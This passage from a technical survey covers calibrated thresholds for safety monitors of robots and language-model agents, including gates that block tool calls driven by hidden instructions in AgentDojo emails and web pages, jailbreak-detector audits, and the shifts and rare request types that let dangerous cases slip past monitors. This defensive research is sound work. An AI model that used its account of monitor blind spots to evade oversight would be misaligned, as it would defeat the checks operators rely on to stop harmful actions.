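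A correlation of one half would require a length scale of about 38. The engineer would then be assuming that the function hardly changes along any single coordinate, which finite data can't confirm. Real hidden states probably vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, but the engineer would have to show that those directions include the ones that matter for safety.

Conformal prediction avoids this problem by reducing each case to one score, as Nath and colleagues do with their latent errors, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, which steering can break because it changes the hidden states that follow, just as a robot's margin changes the errors the robot encounters. Tran and colleagues train their barrier on hidden states from ordinary generation. An operator who wanted a conformal margin would therefore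 have to collect a calibration set with steering switched on, and a new one whenever the steering strength changed.

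## How well do calibrated thresholds work on language-model monitors?

Conformal methods need only one score per case, so an operator can calibrate a threshold for any language-model monitor. When the calibration and test cases come from the same source, the error rate should stay within its target, and in most published experiments it does. Some monitors meet the target with few false alarms, but others meet it only by blocking nearly everything.

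### One threshold against a test at every step

Schirmer and colleagues compared a single calibrated threshold with a monitor called the e-valuator. Both use the same danger score, computed after each step of an answer or each turn of a conversation. The threshold monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. The e-valuator uses the whole history of scores and estimates how much more likely that history would be if the answer were bad than if it were good. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, so a 5% rate requires a ratio of 20. The other version sets its cut-off using held-out good answers.

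The main guarantee in these tests limits false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so the guarantee doesn't cover detection rates, which were only measured.

The first test used maths problems from the MATH collection, and the monitors had to flag wrong solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model that checks individual steps supplied the score. The threshold monitors kept false alarms within every target. On Mistral's solutions, false alarms from the first version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% targets. Its proof requires the true ratio, but the software has to estimate it from calibration data, which may explain the excess.

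The e-valuators caught at least as many wrong solutions as the thresholds did, but caught them later. On average, a threshold monitor's correct alarms came about halfway through the solution. This average covers only the solutions that a monitor caught, so the e-valuators may be slower partly because they caught difficult cases that the thresholds missed.

Two more tests used harmful content, and all the monitors kept false alarms within the target on both. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the score came from a small model fine-tuned on FineHarm's training data, and the threshold monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, the score came from the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard, and every monitor caught less than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the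 scores.

Another score, the probabilities that the answering model gave to its own words, takes almost no extra computation. With a 30% false-alarm target on Mistral's solutions, the monitors caught over 90% of the wrong ones using the step checker and about 50% using these probabilities.

In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues bound the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate, though only on MATH. The miss rate stayed at its target, but low targets led to high false-alarm rates, especially for Claude. They link Claude's higher rates to its larger share of correct solutions. That share can't raise the false-alarm rate directly, because the rate is calculated only over correct solutions. It could do so indirectly, because Claude leaves fewer errors to calibrate on, and a strong model's errors may also be harder to spot. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language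 models that guarantees a bound on the miss rate.

### Why a 5% miss target blocked everything

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested miss-rate calibration on 23 judges, which are language models and dedicated classifiers that score how likely an item is to break a safety rule. The 132 items came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads. There were 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray split the items in half 500 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

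With a 5% miss target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Calibrating for a 5% target requires at least 19 dangerous examples (1/α − 1, where α = 0.05), but half of the 35 attackers' goals is only 17 or 18.

For a 10% target, the 17 or 18 attackers' goals in the calibration half are enough, but only if the monitor misses none of them, so the threshold is their lowest score. With this threshold, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals in the test half but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. If no two scores had been equal, it would have missed between 5% and 6% of the goals. The judges give whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so ties are common and probably made the threshold stricter than necessary.

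With a target miss rate of 20%, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of dangerous items, but the upper confidence bound on its miss rate was 26.4%. Ray tried four targets on each of the 23 judges. Of the 92 resulting thresholds, 24 blocked everything, 26 had an upper bound within the target, and 42 had one above it. In those 42 cases, testing on 35 dangerous items was not enough to confirm that the miss rate met the target. These results are still consistent with the average guarantee, which follows from exchangeability.

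### When blocking changes what the agent does

A test on a fixed list of items assumes that blocking one item has no effect on the next. A real agent reacts to a blocked call, and may give up, repeat it or try another tool.

Ray therefore ran a complete agent, built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, through 949 AgentDojo episodes with attacks. A gate scored each proposed tool call from 0 to 1 and dropped the call if its score was at or above a threshold.

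| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 episodes | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

Neither threshold came from the calibration procedure, so no miss-rate guarantee applies to these runs. The 7B judge's improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The 3B judge's improvement is much too large to be chance. But in the 560 episodes of office work, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the 3B judge blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

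Gemma-2-9B did no better as a gate. Ray tried it at three high thresholds on two groups of tasks and found no significant reduction in successful attacks. On banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes.

Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks sometimes succeed, and compared each episode with and without the 3B gate. In 34 episodes the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in five it succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes these five as evidence that blocking one call can lead the agent into a different attack. Some of the five may be noise, because the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between runs of the same episodes.

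Ray's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on those five episodes, uses a small counterexample to prove that scores and records from unblocked runs can't determine how a gate will perform. Suppose agents A and B each make two calls per episode, and the first call is dangerous 20% of the time. The judge gives every call the same score, so it can't tell which calls are dangerous. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks the first call, A's second call is still harmless, but B tries again, and its second call is dangerous half the time.

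Without a gate, the two agents produce identical records, and the judge has the same error rates on both. But to stop every dangerous call, a gate needs to block only the first call from A but both calls from B. It then blocks an average of 0.8 harmless calls per episode for A and 1.3 for B. An operator can learn which figure applies only by blocking some calls and watching what the agent does.

A single threshold may also be the wrong kind of rule for such an agent. Ray solved another two-step model exactly, in which a blocked call's score gives information about the next call. With a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, a gate that remembered the first score blocked 0.55 harmless calls per episode, while the best fixed-threshold gate blocked 1.14.

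### Miss budgets for whole episodes

An agent that makes many calls gives its monitor many chances to miss a dangerous one. The simplest way to limit the risk over an episode is to divide the allowed risk equally among its calls, as Nath and colleagues did with the steps of a robot's plan. This works even if the misses are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. But a 1% limit over ten calls allows only 0.1% per call, which requires at least 999 dangerous calls for calibration.

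The alternative is to treat each episode as one case. An episode counts as a failure if the gate allows any dangerous call, which happens exactly when the lowest score among its dangerous calls is below the threshold. Ray proves that calibrating on this loss gives the same limit without dividing it among the calls. A 1% limit then requires only 99 episodes, however many calls each contains.

Whole-episode calibration requires entire episodes to be exchangeable. As with single requests, the operator should calibrate only on dangerous cases, which here are episodes that contain a dangerous call. With either method, the dangerous calls that occur in use must resemble the recorded ones, but blocking can make them differ.

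### Calibrating on paraphrases

Most operators have too few dangerous examples, but anyone can produce more harmless ones by rewording the ones they have. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi assumes that a harmless prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases and sets a separate threshold for each prompt on that basis. The resulting guarantee covers false alarms but not misses.

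Punjabi tested five production classifiers, among them OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, on 150 harmless prompts from two collections that test for excessive refusals. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected 5–92% of the harmless paraphrases. Calibration brought the false-alarm rates to 11–23%. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the detection rates fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

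Four of the five classifiers detected only 10% to 14% of the harmful requests after calibration. Their false-alarm rates were about as high, so an alarm was weak evidence that a request was harmful. The method may partly explain these results. If a harmful request's threshold is set from its own paraphrases, which are also harmful, a consistent classifier gives them all similar scores and the original request doesn't stand out. Punjabi therefore also proposes using the method to find out which classifiers respond to the wording of a request.

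### Separate budgets for the parts of a tool call

An agent paying an invoice that arrived by email may take the amount from the email, but hidden text in that email must not change the account that receives the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each kind of argument in a tool call its own threshold and risk budget. The kinds include targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content.

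A single budget for all arguments can hide failures on a rare kind of argument, just as an overall miss rate can hide failures in Welsh. Targets were about 12% of the arguments in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded in changing 10.5% of targets under an overall budget of 10% and none under separate budgets. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the monitor allowed every target that an attacker had changed.

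The smaller groups have too few examples to calibrate separately. Each of the six tested models had between 145 and 531 targets for calibration, enough for a 1% budget. Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 per calibration set and sometimes none. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands, so the 1% guarantee covers the average of the pool, which can again hide failures in credentials. A 95%-confidence guarantee for credentials alone would require about 300 examples, but the six models together supplied about 91.

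These budgets limit the share of all arguments of one kind that an attacker changes and the monitor allows. In the tests, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of these arguments, so this share was close to the miss rate, which is the share of attacked arguments that the monitor allows. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so the budgeted share would be much lower than the miss rate. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating on attacked arguments alone bounds the miss rate itself.

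The protection substantially reduced task completion. Without a defence, the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks and 39.7% of attacks succeeded. With separate budgets, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate fell to 9.9% when the system cancelled every flagged call and 25.2% when it replaced the flagged argument with a trusted value. A fixed threshold with no guarantee let 2.1% of attacks succeed, with completion rates of 27.2% under cancellation and 32.3% under replacement. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't account for how the agents would have reacted to an intervention.

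### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

A strict threshold disrupts users less if an alarm triggers a second opinion instead of a refusal. Conformal routing applies this idea by letting one model answer when it is likely to do well and sending the other cases elsewhere.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) describes a method that sends each question to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much. A small classifier predicts from the question whether Mixtral's answer will be good enough. A Clopper–Pearson bound sets the classifier's threshold so that, with high confidence, the failure rate among questions sent to Mixtral stays below a limit. On tests of maths and general knowledge, the method kept the failure rate within limits between 5% and 50% at the stated confidence. With a threshold simply tuned on validation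 data, the failure rate exceeded the limit on the maths test.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the score gap between the first model's highest-scoring answer and its other answers. If the gap is large enough, the system gives the highest-scoring answer. Otherwise a more cautious or more accurate model, called the guardian, chooses among the leading answers. Conformal risk control sets the required gap.

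On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 nano alone answered 55.9% of questions correctly, and the guardian, GPT-4.1, answered 83.3%. Overman and Bayati calibrated on 400 questions and allowed accuracy to fall at most five percentage points below the guardian's. The combined system reached 80.6%, but it sent 79% of questions to the guardian and cost 84% as much as using the guardian for everything. A router that chose between the models at random was only 1.6 points less accurate at the same cost, so the main benefit of calibration here was the guarantee on accuracy loss.

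A second test used pairs of answers in which the more helpful one was less safe. Human annotators had rated each answer's severity from 0 to 3, and the guardian was a rule that always picked the answer with the lower rating. With a risk budget of 0.10, the chosen answers were on average 0.08 points more severe than the safer ones, and the guardian decided 92% of cases. With a budget of 0.30, the average excess was 0.245 points and the guardian decided 72%. A real guardian would have to judge severity itself and would sometimes be wrong. Both tests also supplied a fixed list of answers, which a chatbot writing freely doesn't have.

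### Better scores and more dangerous examples

Calibration sets the balance between misses and false alarms, but it can't improve the trade-off between them. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that each source of information has a trade-off that no rule using the same information can beat, as long as blocking doesn't change later cases.

Ray's second experiment separates the effect of the score from that of the sample size. Qwen2.5 models of four sizes judged 60 labelled tool calls. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random dangerous call scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

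| Judge | AUC | Harmless calls blocked, 5% miss target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.53 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3B | 0.92 | 100% | 58% | 15% |
| 7B | 0.98 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 32B | 0.998 | 100% | 4% | 0% |

At 5%, the calibration sets had too few dangerous calls, so even a nearly perfect judge had to block everything. At 10%, they had enough, and whether the monitor was usable depended on the quality of the judge.

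More examples don't make up for a score that separates harmful from harmless tasks poorly. Ray tested eight judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones. At a target miss rate of 10% on harmful tasks, the judges still blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless ones.

A score can be poor because the judge lacks information. A request to transfer money is harmless if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page, but the 132 AgentDojo items didn't include the source of the request. Ray also built 123 pairs in which the tool call and text were the same and only the source of the instruction differed. The 7B judge gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. The 3B judge did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

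A monitor's score can also be poor because the monitor was trained to detect a different kind of danger. Llama Guard 3, which was built to recognise harmful content, missed 15% of the dangerous calls in the set of 60 calls and 46% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% on each.

The AUC is only a rough guide to a score's quality, because the threshold needed to meet a low miss target depends on the few dangerous cases with the lowest scores. Rahman and colleagues tested two scores on reworded attacks and found AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76. After calibration to the same budget, the monitor interfered with 77% of harmless arguments when it used the first score and 38% when it used the second.

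An operator can find out whether more dangerous examples or a better score would help more before paying for either. If there are too few dangerous examples for the target, the money should go towards finding more. If there are several thousand and the threshold still stops most harmless requests, the operator needs a better score, perhaps from a judge that can see where each instruction came from.

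## Can a margin be set in advance for inputs that change?

Most calibration experiments draw their calibration and test cases from the same source, but a monitor in use receives whatever people send it. An operator can set a margin in advance for changing inputs only by assuming something about the change, such as which inputs will become more common or how large the change can be. This assumption can't come from the calibration data, which were collected before the change.

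### What a shift does to the rank argument

Under exchangeability, a new dangerous request is equally likely to take any rank among the 501 scores. The monitor in the earlier example missed four of the 500 calibration requests, all in Welsh, so its miss rate is 8% in Welsh and zero in English. If Welsh grows from 10% to 40% of dangerous requests, the overall miss rate rises to about 3.2%, even though the classifier and threshold are the same and Welsh requests are no harder to detect. Exchangeability no longer holds because the new request is more likely to be in Welsh than a random calibration request is, and therefore more likely to rank near the bottom.

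A small shift in the inputs can break a guarantee. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrated 95% prediction intervals on nine public data sets, then made some kinds of test case more common. Coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, often fell below 95% even when the change was small. They also cite a study that rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original procedures and found that published models' error rates were 50% to 100% higher on the new sets.

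### Weighting the calibration cases

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs will change, they can weight the calibration cases to match. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common that input is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. If Welsh requests go from 10% of inputs in calibration to 40% in use, and the rest are English, each Welsh case has a weight of 40/10, or 4, and each English case has a weight of 60/90, or 2/3.

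The proof adapts the rank argument. In the earlier example, three requests score 2, 5 and 9. If only the one scoring 2 is in Welsh, each request's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, rather than equal for all three. The Welsh request is therefore the new one with probability 4/(4 + 2/3 + 2/3), or three quarters.

A 1% target requires that the missed calibration cases and the new request together make up at most 1% of the total weight. The 500 calibration weights add up to 500. A new Welsh request has a weight of 4, which raises the total to 504 and the limit to 5.04. That leaves 1.04 for missed calibration cases, which is less than the weight of one Welsh request. For Welsh requests, the threshold must therefore catch all four of the calibration requests that the monitor used to miss. For English requests, it may still miss one of them.

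This restores the average guarantee if the ratios are correct and the same inputs are dangerous as before (covariate shift). It also reduces the effective sample size, which is estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 500²/1,000, so the 500 requests provide about as much information as 250 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases on average. Coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the shifted ones and converted its probabilities into ratios. The test was fairly easy because there were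 only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form assumed by one of the two types of classifier they used.

Text has far more dimensions, and the operator needs the ratio among dangerous requests, which make up one in 100,000 requests. If the calibration requests came from ordinary traffic and the same inputs are still dangerous, the operator can use the ratio in all traffic instead, because the two ratios differ only by a constant factor that cancels out. If hired testers wrote the calibration requests, comparing old traffic with new doesn't show how the testers' requests differ from real ones.

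Weighting also can't correct for a kind of request that is missing from the calibration set, because its likelihood ratio is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply weighting to label shift, where the labels change in frequency but the inputs within each label stay the same. An operator who calibrates only on dangerous cases doesn't need the label-shift correction.

### A bound on the lost coverage

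An operator who doesn't know the ratios can still limit the damage if the shift is small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It also equals the smallest share of cases that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound is

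lost coverage ≤ Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Z is the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped, and d is the total variation distance. The operator chooses each weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance, giving more weight to cases that seem likely to resemble the new one. The bound requires no assumption about the data. If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change their distribution, so the bound is zero.

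For independent cases, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose all 500 calibration requests come from one distribution and new dangerous requests come from another, 0.5% away. With equal weights, the miss rate could rise by almost one percentage point, which weakens the guarantee from 1% to about 2%. For this case, Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use a simpler bound that limits the loss to the distance itself, giving a guarantee of 1.5%. A one-point loss hardly matters for a coverage target of 90%, which is typical in this literature, but it doubles a miss rate of 1%.

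Giving old cases less weight reduces the bound when the data drift gradually. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method of Barber and colleagues stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound from coverage to average losses such as the miss rate. But low weights shrink the effective sample. In one of the paper's experiments, the weight falls by 1% for each step back in time, so the calibration weights can never add up to more than 99. The new case, with a weight of 1, therefore always makes up more than 1% of the total, and a 1% miss target would require blocking everything however many examples the operator collected.

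Measuring the distance on the scores instead of the full inputs may give a much smaller bound. A change of topic that leaves the scores of dangerous requests unchanged does not increase the bound. But Farinhas and colleagues note that the true distance is typically unknown, and Barber and colleagues call the bound meaningless if it is extremely large. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

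### Preparing for the worst shift in a set

The operator can avoid weakening the guarantee by choosing a stricter threshold that keeps the miss rate at 1% for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. Statisticians call these distributions an ambiguity set. This is the worst-case design used in robust control, applied to a set of possible distributions instead of a set of possible braking forces. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts outside the set, just as the robot's guarantee didn't cover the wet floor.

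Cauchois and colleagues define the set with an f-divergence, a family of measures of how far the likelihood ratio departs from 1. They prove that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary threshold for a stricter target, which depends only on the original target, the chosen divergence and the size r of the set. For the chi-square divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, a miss rate of m before the shift can rise to at most

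m + √(2r m(1 − m)).

The growth of Welsh from 10% to 40% has a chi-square divergence of 0.5. To keep the miss rate at 1% under every shift of that size, the operator would have to calibrate for a miss rate of 0.0098%, which takes about 10,200 dangerous examples. With the weighting method, 500 were enough. The weighting method needs fewer because it uses the specific change, while covering every shift of the same size includes shifts that concentrate on whatever requests the monitor misses. With 500 examples, the operator can cover every shift up to a size of about 0.016, which allows for a rise in the Welsh share from 10% to about 15%.

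These f-divergence sets also exclude any distribution that contains cases impossible under the calibration distribution. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by using two numbers, ε and ρ. Every score may move by up to ε (a local change), and a share ρ of cases may be replaced by anything (a global change).

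In the worst case for a monitor, every dangerous request scores ε lower than before, and a share ρ of the requests that the monitor would have caught now score below the threshold. The operator can therefore lower the threshold by ε and calibrate for a miss rate of α − ρ instead of α. (In the paper, high scores mark the cases that fit the model badly, so the threshold moves up by ε and its quantile level rises by ρ.) Allowing for the local change, ε, adds false alarms but requires no additional examples, whereas allowing for the global change, ρ, uses up part of the permitted miss rate.

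For the 500 dangerous requests, let ε be zero. If the monitor misses m of them, the theorem of Aolaritei and colleagues bounds the miss rate after the shift by (m + 1)/501 + ρ. They also give a ready-made formula for the threshold, which rounds more cautiously:

| Displaced share ρ | Misses allowed among 500, theorem | Misses allowed among 500, ready-made formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2% | 3 | 2 |
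| 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7% | 0 | Block everything |
| 0.9% | Block everything | Block everything |

With the theorem, only the block-all threshold remains once ρ exceeds about 0.8%. With the formula, this happens above about 0.6%. More examples help up to a point. At 0.9%, the operator would need at least 999 dangerous requests. Once ρ reaches 1%, no number is enough, because the displaced requests alone could use up the whole permitted miss rate. A new kind of request that makes up one in a hundred dangerous requests therefore defeats a 1% target, unless the operator can assume that the classifier will catch some of them. (An attacker who is looking for such requests has no reason to stay within any stated share.)

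If the score has a Lipschitz bound k, ε can be set to k times the furthest that any input can move. In tests on images with added noise, Aolaritei and colleagues found that a Lipschitz constant estimated from data gave a rather loose bound. They used k = 2 instead because it was enough to keep coverage on target there.

### How large is the shift?

All these sets need a size, which Cauchois and colleagues estimate from variation within the calibration data. One version of their method finds the direction in which the model's scores get worse, such as later dates or a particular group of users. It then makes the set large enough to keep the guarantee for every sufficiently large group of cases along that direction. If a threshold works for each subgroup, it also works for any new mixture of them. Cauchois and colleagues consider the method well motivated but heuristic. It can't allow for a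 kind of request that the calibration set doesn't contain, and small subgroups, such as the 50 Welsh requests, have too few cases for a 1% target.

An operator can use unlabelled data from deployment to see how the inputs have changed, for example by counting the requests in Welsh, comparing the distribution of scores with last month's, or training a model to tell old traffic from new. Correia and Louizos use such data to bound the loss of coverage. A classifier scores every possible label, so even when the correct label is unknown, its score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits how far the distribution of correct-label scores can have moved. They don't use total variation distance to measure the shift because it is impractical to estimate from samples alone.

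Their main bound averages the lost coverage over all possible targets from 0% to 100%, so it only weakly limits the loss at any one low target. A loss of 50 percentage points at every miss target between 0% and 1%, with no loss elsewhere, would add only half a point to the average. For a monitor of rare dangers, unlabelled data are even less informative. If 100 of a day's 10 million requests are dangerous, they could be any 100, including 100 that the monitor let through, so the traffic alone is compatible with any miss rate.

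Unlabelled data also can't show a change in which inputs are dangerous. Suppose one user a day asks a harmless question about a common chemical, and then someone publishes a shortcut that makes that question dangerous. If one user a day keeps asking it, the traffic stays the same, so no analysis of the traffic can detect the change. But there are now 101 dangerous requests a day instead of 100, and the new kind makes up 0.99% of them, which is above the 0.8% limit for 500 calibration requests.

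Labels would reveal the change, but they make the ambiguity set less useful. To be 95% confident that new kinds make up less than 0.5% of dangerous requests, the operator would need 598 recent dangerous requests, none of them of a new kind. An operator with that many recent dangerous requests could calibrate on them directly. An ambiguity set is therefore most useful when prior knowledge limits the shift, or when the margin has to last until new labels arrive.

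### Tests on wildlife photographs and a simulated vehicle

The iWildCam data set contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras. A classifier trained on some cameras does worse on others because the background, lighting and mix of species differ. Correia and Louizos used this data set to test conformal prediction, which here outputs a set of possible species that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated on 300 labelled photographs from the original distribution and used 300 unlabelled ones from the new distribution to correct for the shift.

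| Correction | Coverage | Average number of species in the set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 24.4 |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 80.3% | 25.8 |
| Weights from the lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 37.5 |
| Weights from model-drawn and random labels | 88.2% | 46.2 |
| Optimal threshold for the new photographs | 90.0% | 51.6 |

Estimated likelihood ratios hardly helped. The next two methods choose the calibration weights that minimise the bound on lost coverage. The first uses the lowest and highest score for each photograph, so the true score always lies between them. The second replaces these with the scores of a label drawn from the model's predictions and a label drawn at random. The distribution of the true scores is not guaranteed to lie between these two, although it usually did in the experiments. The second method came closer to the target despite its weaker theoretical basis,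 but neither reached it.

All of these corrections failed under a heavier shift. On the most severely distorted images of ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults, coverage was 29.8% without a correction, 48.2% with estimated ratios and 84.0% with the best weighting method. Correia and Louizos also warn that their weights can reduce coverage when there is little or no shift, so an operator should first check whether the inputs have shifted.

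Aolaritei and colleagues also tested their sets on iWildCam, trying values of ε up to 2 and of ρ up to 2%. Some combinations reached 90% coverage with sets of about seven species out of 182, but they identified those combinations from coverage on the labelled test photographs. The result shows that a suitable set exists for this shift, but it doesn't show that an operator could have chosen it beforehand. They leave estimating ε and ρ to future work.

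When a vehicle's inputs shift, the cause is often measurable, such as traffic density. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a simulation where a vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The planner predicts where the obstacles will go and keeps clear of a region around each prediction. These regions are meant to contain the obstacles' true paths in 90% of runs. The obstacles drift sideways by different amounts across ten test environments.

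The planner briefly measures the obstacles' sideways speed. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors typical of that speed, and the planner calibrates its margin on them. Because the artificial errors don't quite match the real ones, Rahaman and colleagues add a further margin from an ambiguity set that allows only local changes. They assume that every error has moved by at most a stated amount and that none has been replaced by something unrelated.

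A margin calibrated once in a single set of conditions led to frequent collisions when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Collisions also occurred with artificial errors but no further margin. With the further margin, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle almost never crashed. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when obstacles left their predicted regions, because the vehicle could react to what it saw. Chatbot monitors usually can't react in this way once an answer has reached the user.

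The generative model was trained on five of the ten environments, and the other five lay between or close to them, so the test provides little evidence about conditions far from the training data. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions, or from the most similar conditions they have data for. Otherwise, they say, an engineer can treat it as a tuning parameter, as in robust control. Their guarantee also doesn't yet cover shifts the vehicle itself causes, for example when other drivers respond to the wider gap it leaves.

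## Can a margin be checked and adjusted while the system runs?

A robot's controller can check within a tenth of a second whether the margin was wide enough by comparing the robot's actual position with the predicted one. After enough comparisons, it can replace a cautious margin with a smaller one or detect that conditions have changed. The statistical method must stay valid even though the controller checks the results constantly and the margin influences the data. Most methods also require a record of whether the safeguard failed at each step, which the operator of a chatbot monitor rarely has.

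### Evidence that stays valid at every step

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a gambler starts with one dollar and plays a fair game, the amount they end with is an e-value.

Suppose an engineer wants to show that the barrier loss (the shortfall between the predicted and the real value of h) exceeds a margin less than 10% of the time. The engineer tries to refute the hypothesis that the chance of an exceedance is at least 10% at every step. In an example from Trakas and colleagues, the evidence starts at 1. Each step on which the loss stays within the margin multiplies it by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance of an exceedance is exactly 10%, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average.

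By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that this kind of evidence ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 5% chance of error, the threshold is 20, and 62 successes in a row are enough to reach it, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. The engineer can check after every step and stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20. The steps needn't be independent, which matters for a robot whose errors depend on where it has just been.

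Both factors come from the formula 1 + λ(α − Z), where α is the tested risk, Z is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, here 0.5. One exceedance raises the number of successes needed from 62 to 74. With the largest permitted bet, λ = 1.11, the test needs only 29 successes, as many as a test with a fixed sample size, but a single exceedance permanently reduces the evidence to zero. With λ = 0.5, the evidence tends to shrink if the true exceedance rate is above about 7.5%, so the test would seldom certify a margin with a true rate of 9%. Trakas and colleagues therefore average the evidence from several bet sizes.

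### Certifying a smaller margin from live data

Their controller starts with a wide margin that the engineer knows is safe and tests several smaller candidates at once. A loss that exceeds one candidate also exceeds every smaller one, so a larger candidate always has at least as much evidence that it is safe. Because of this ordering, the controller can test every candidate at the full error level δ instead of dividing δ among them.

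A certificate shows only that the risk was below the tested level at some moment during the test. In a simulation of daily falls in a stock price, the test certified a margin of 2.3% on day 725. The chance of a larger fall was below the 5% limit that day but later rose above it again.

The controller therefore tests for a lower risk than it will accept. In one setting it tests for 25% and accepts 30%, which leaves a buffer of five percentage points. At each step it calculates an upper bound on how much the risk could have risen since the test. The bound grows with the change in the robot's state and command, and includes an allowance for changing disturbances. The controller uses the smallest certified margin for which the bound fits within the buffer, or the full margin if no certified margin meets this condition. It also starts new tests every 50 steps and divides the permitted error δ,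 here 20%, among them.

Trakas and colleagues ran each method 200 times in their simulated maze:

| Method | Average margin, share of full margin | Steps that violated the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Certified margins, loosest bound on rising risk | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified margins, tightest bound on rising risk | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
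| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |

With the tightest bound, certification cut the average margin by 48% and the average trip time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. Quantile tracking, which widens the margin after each exceedance and narrows it otherwise, achieved almost the same reductions. The main difference was that the certified controller never used a small margin when the risk was above the limit.

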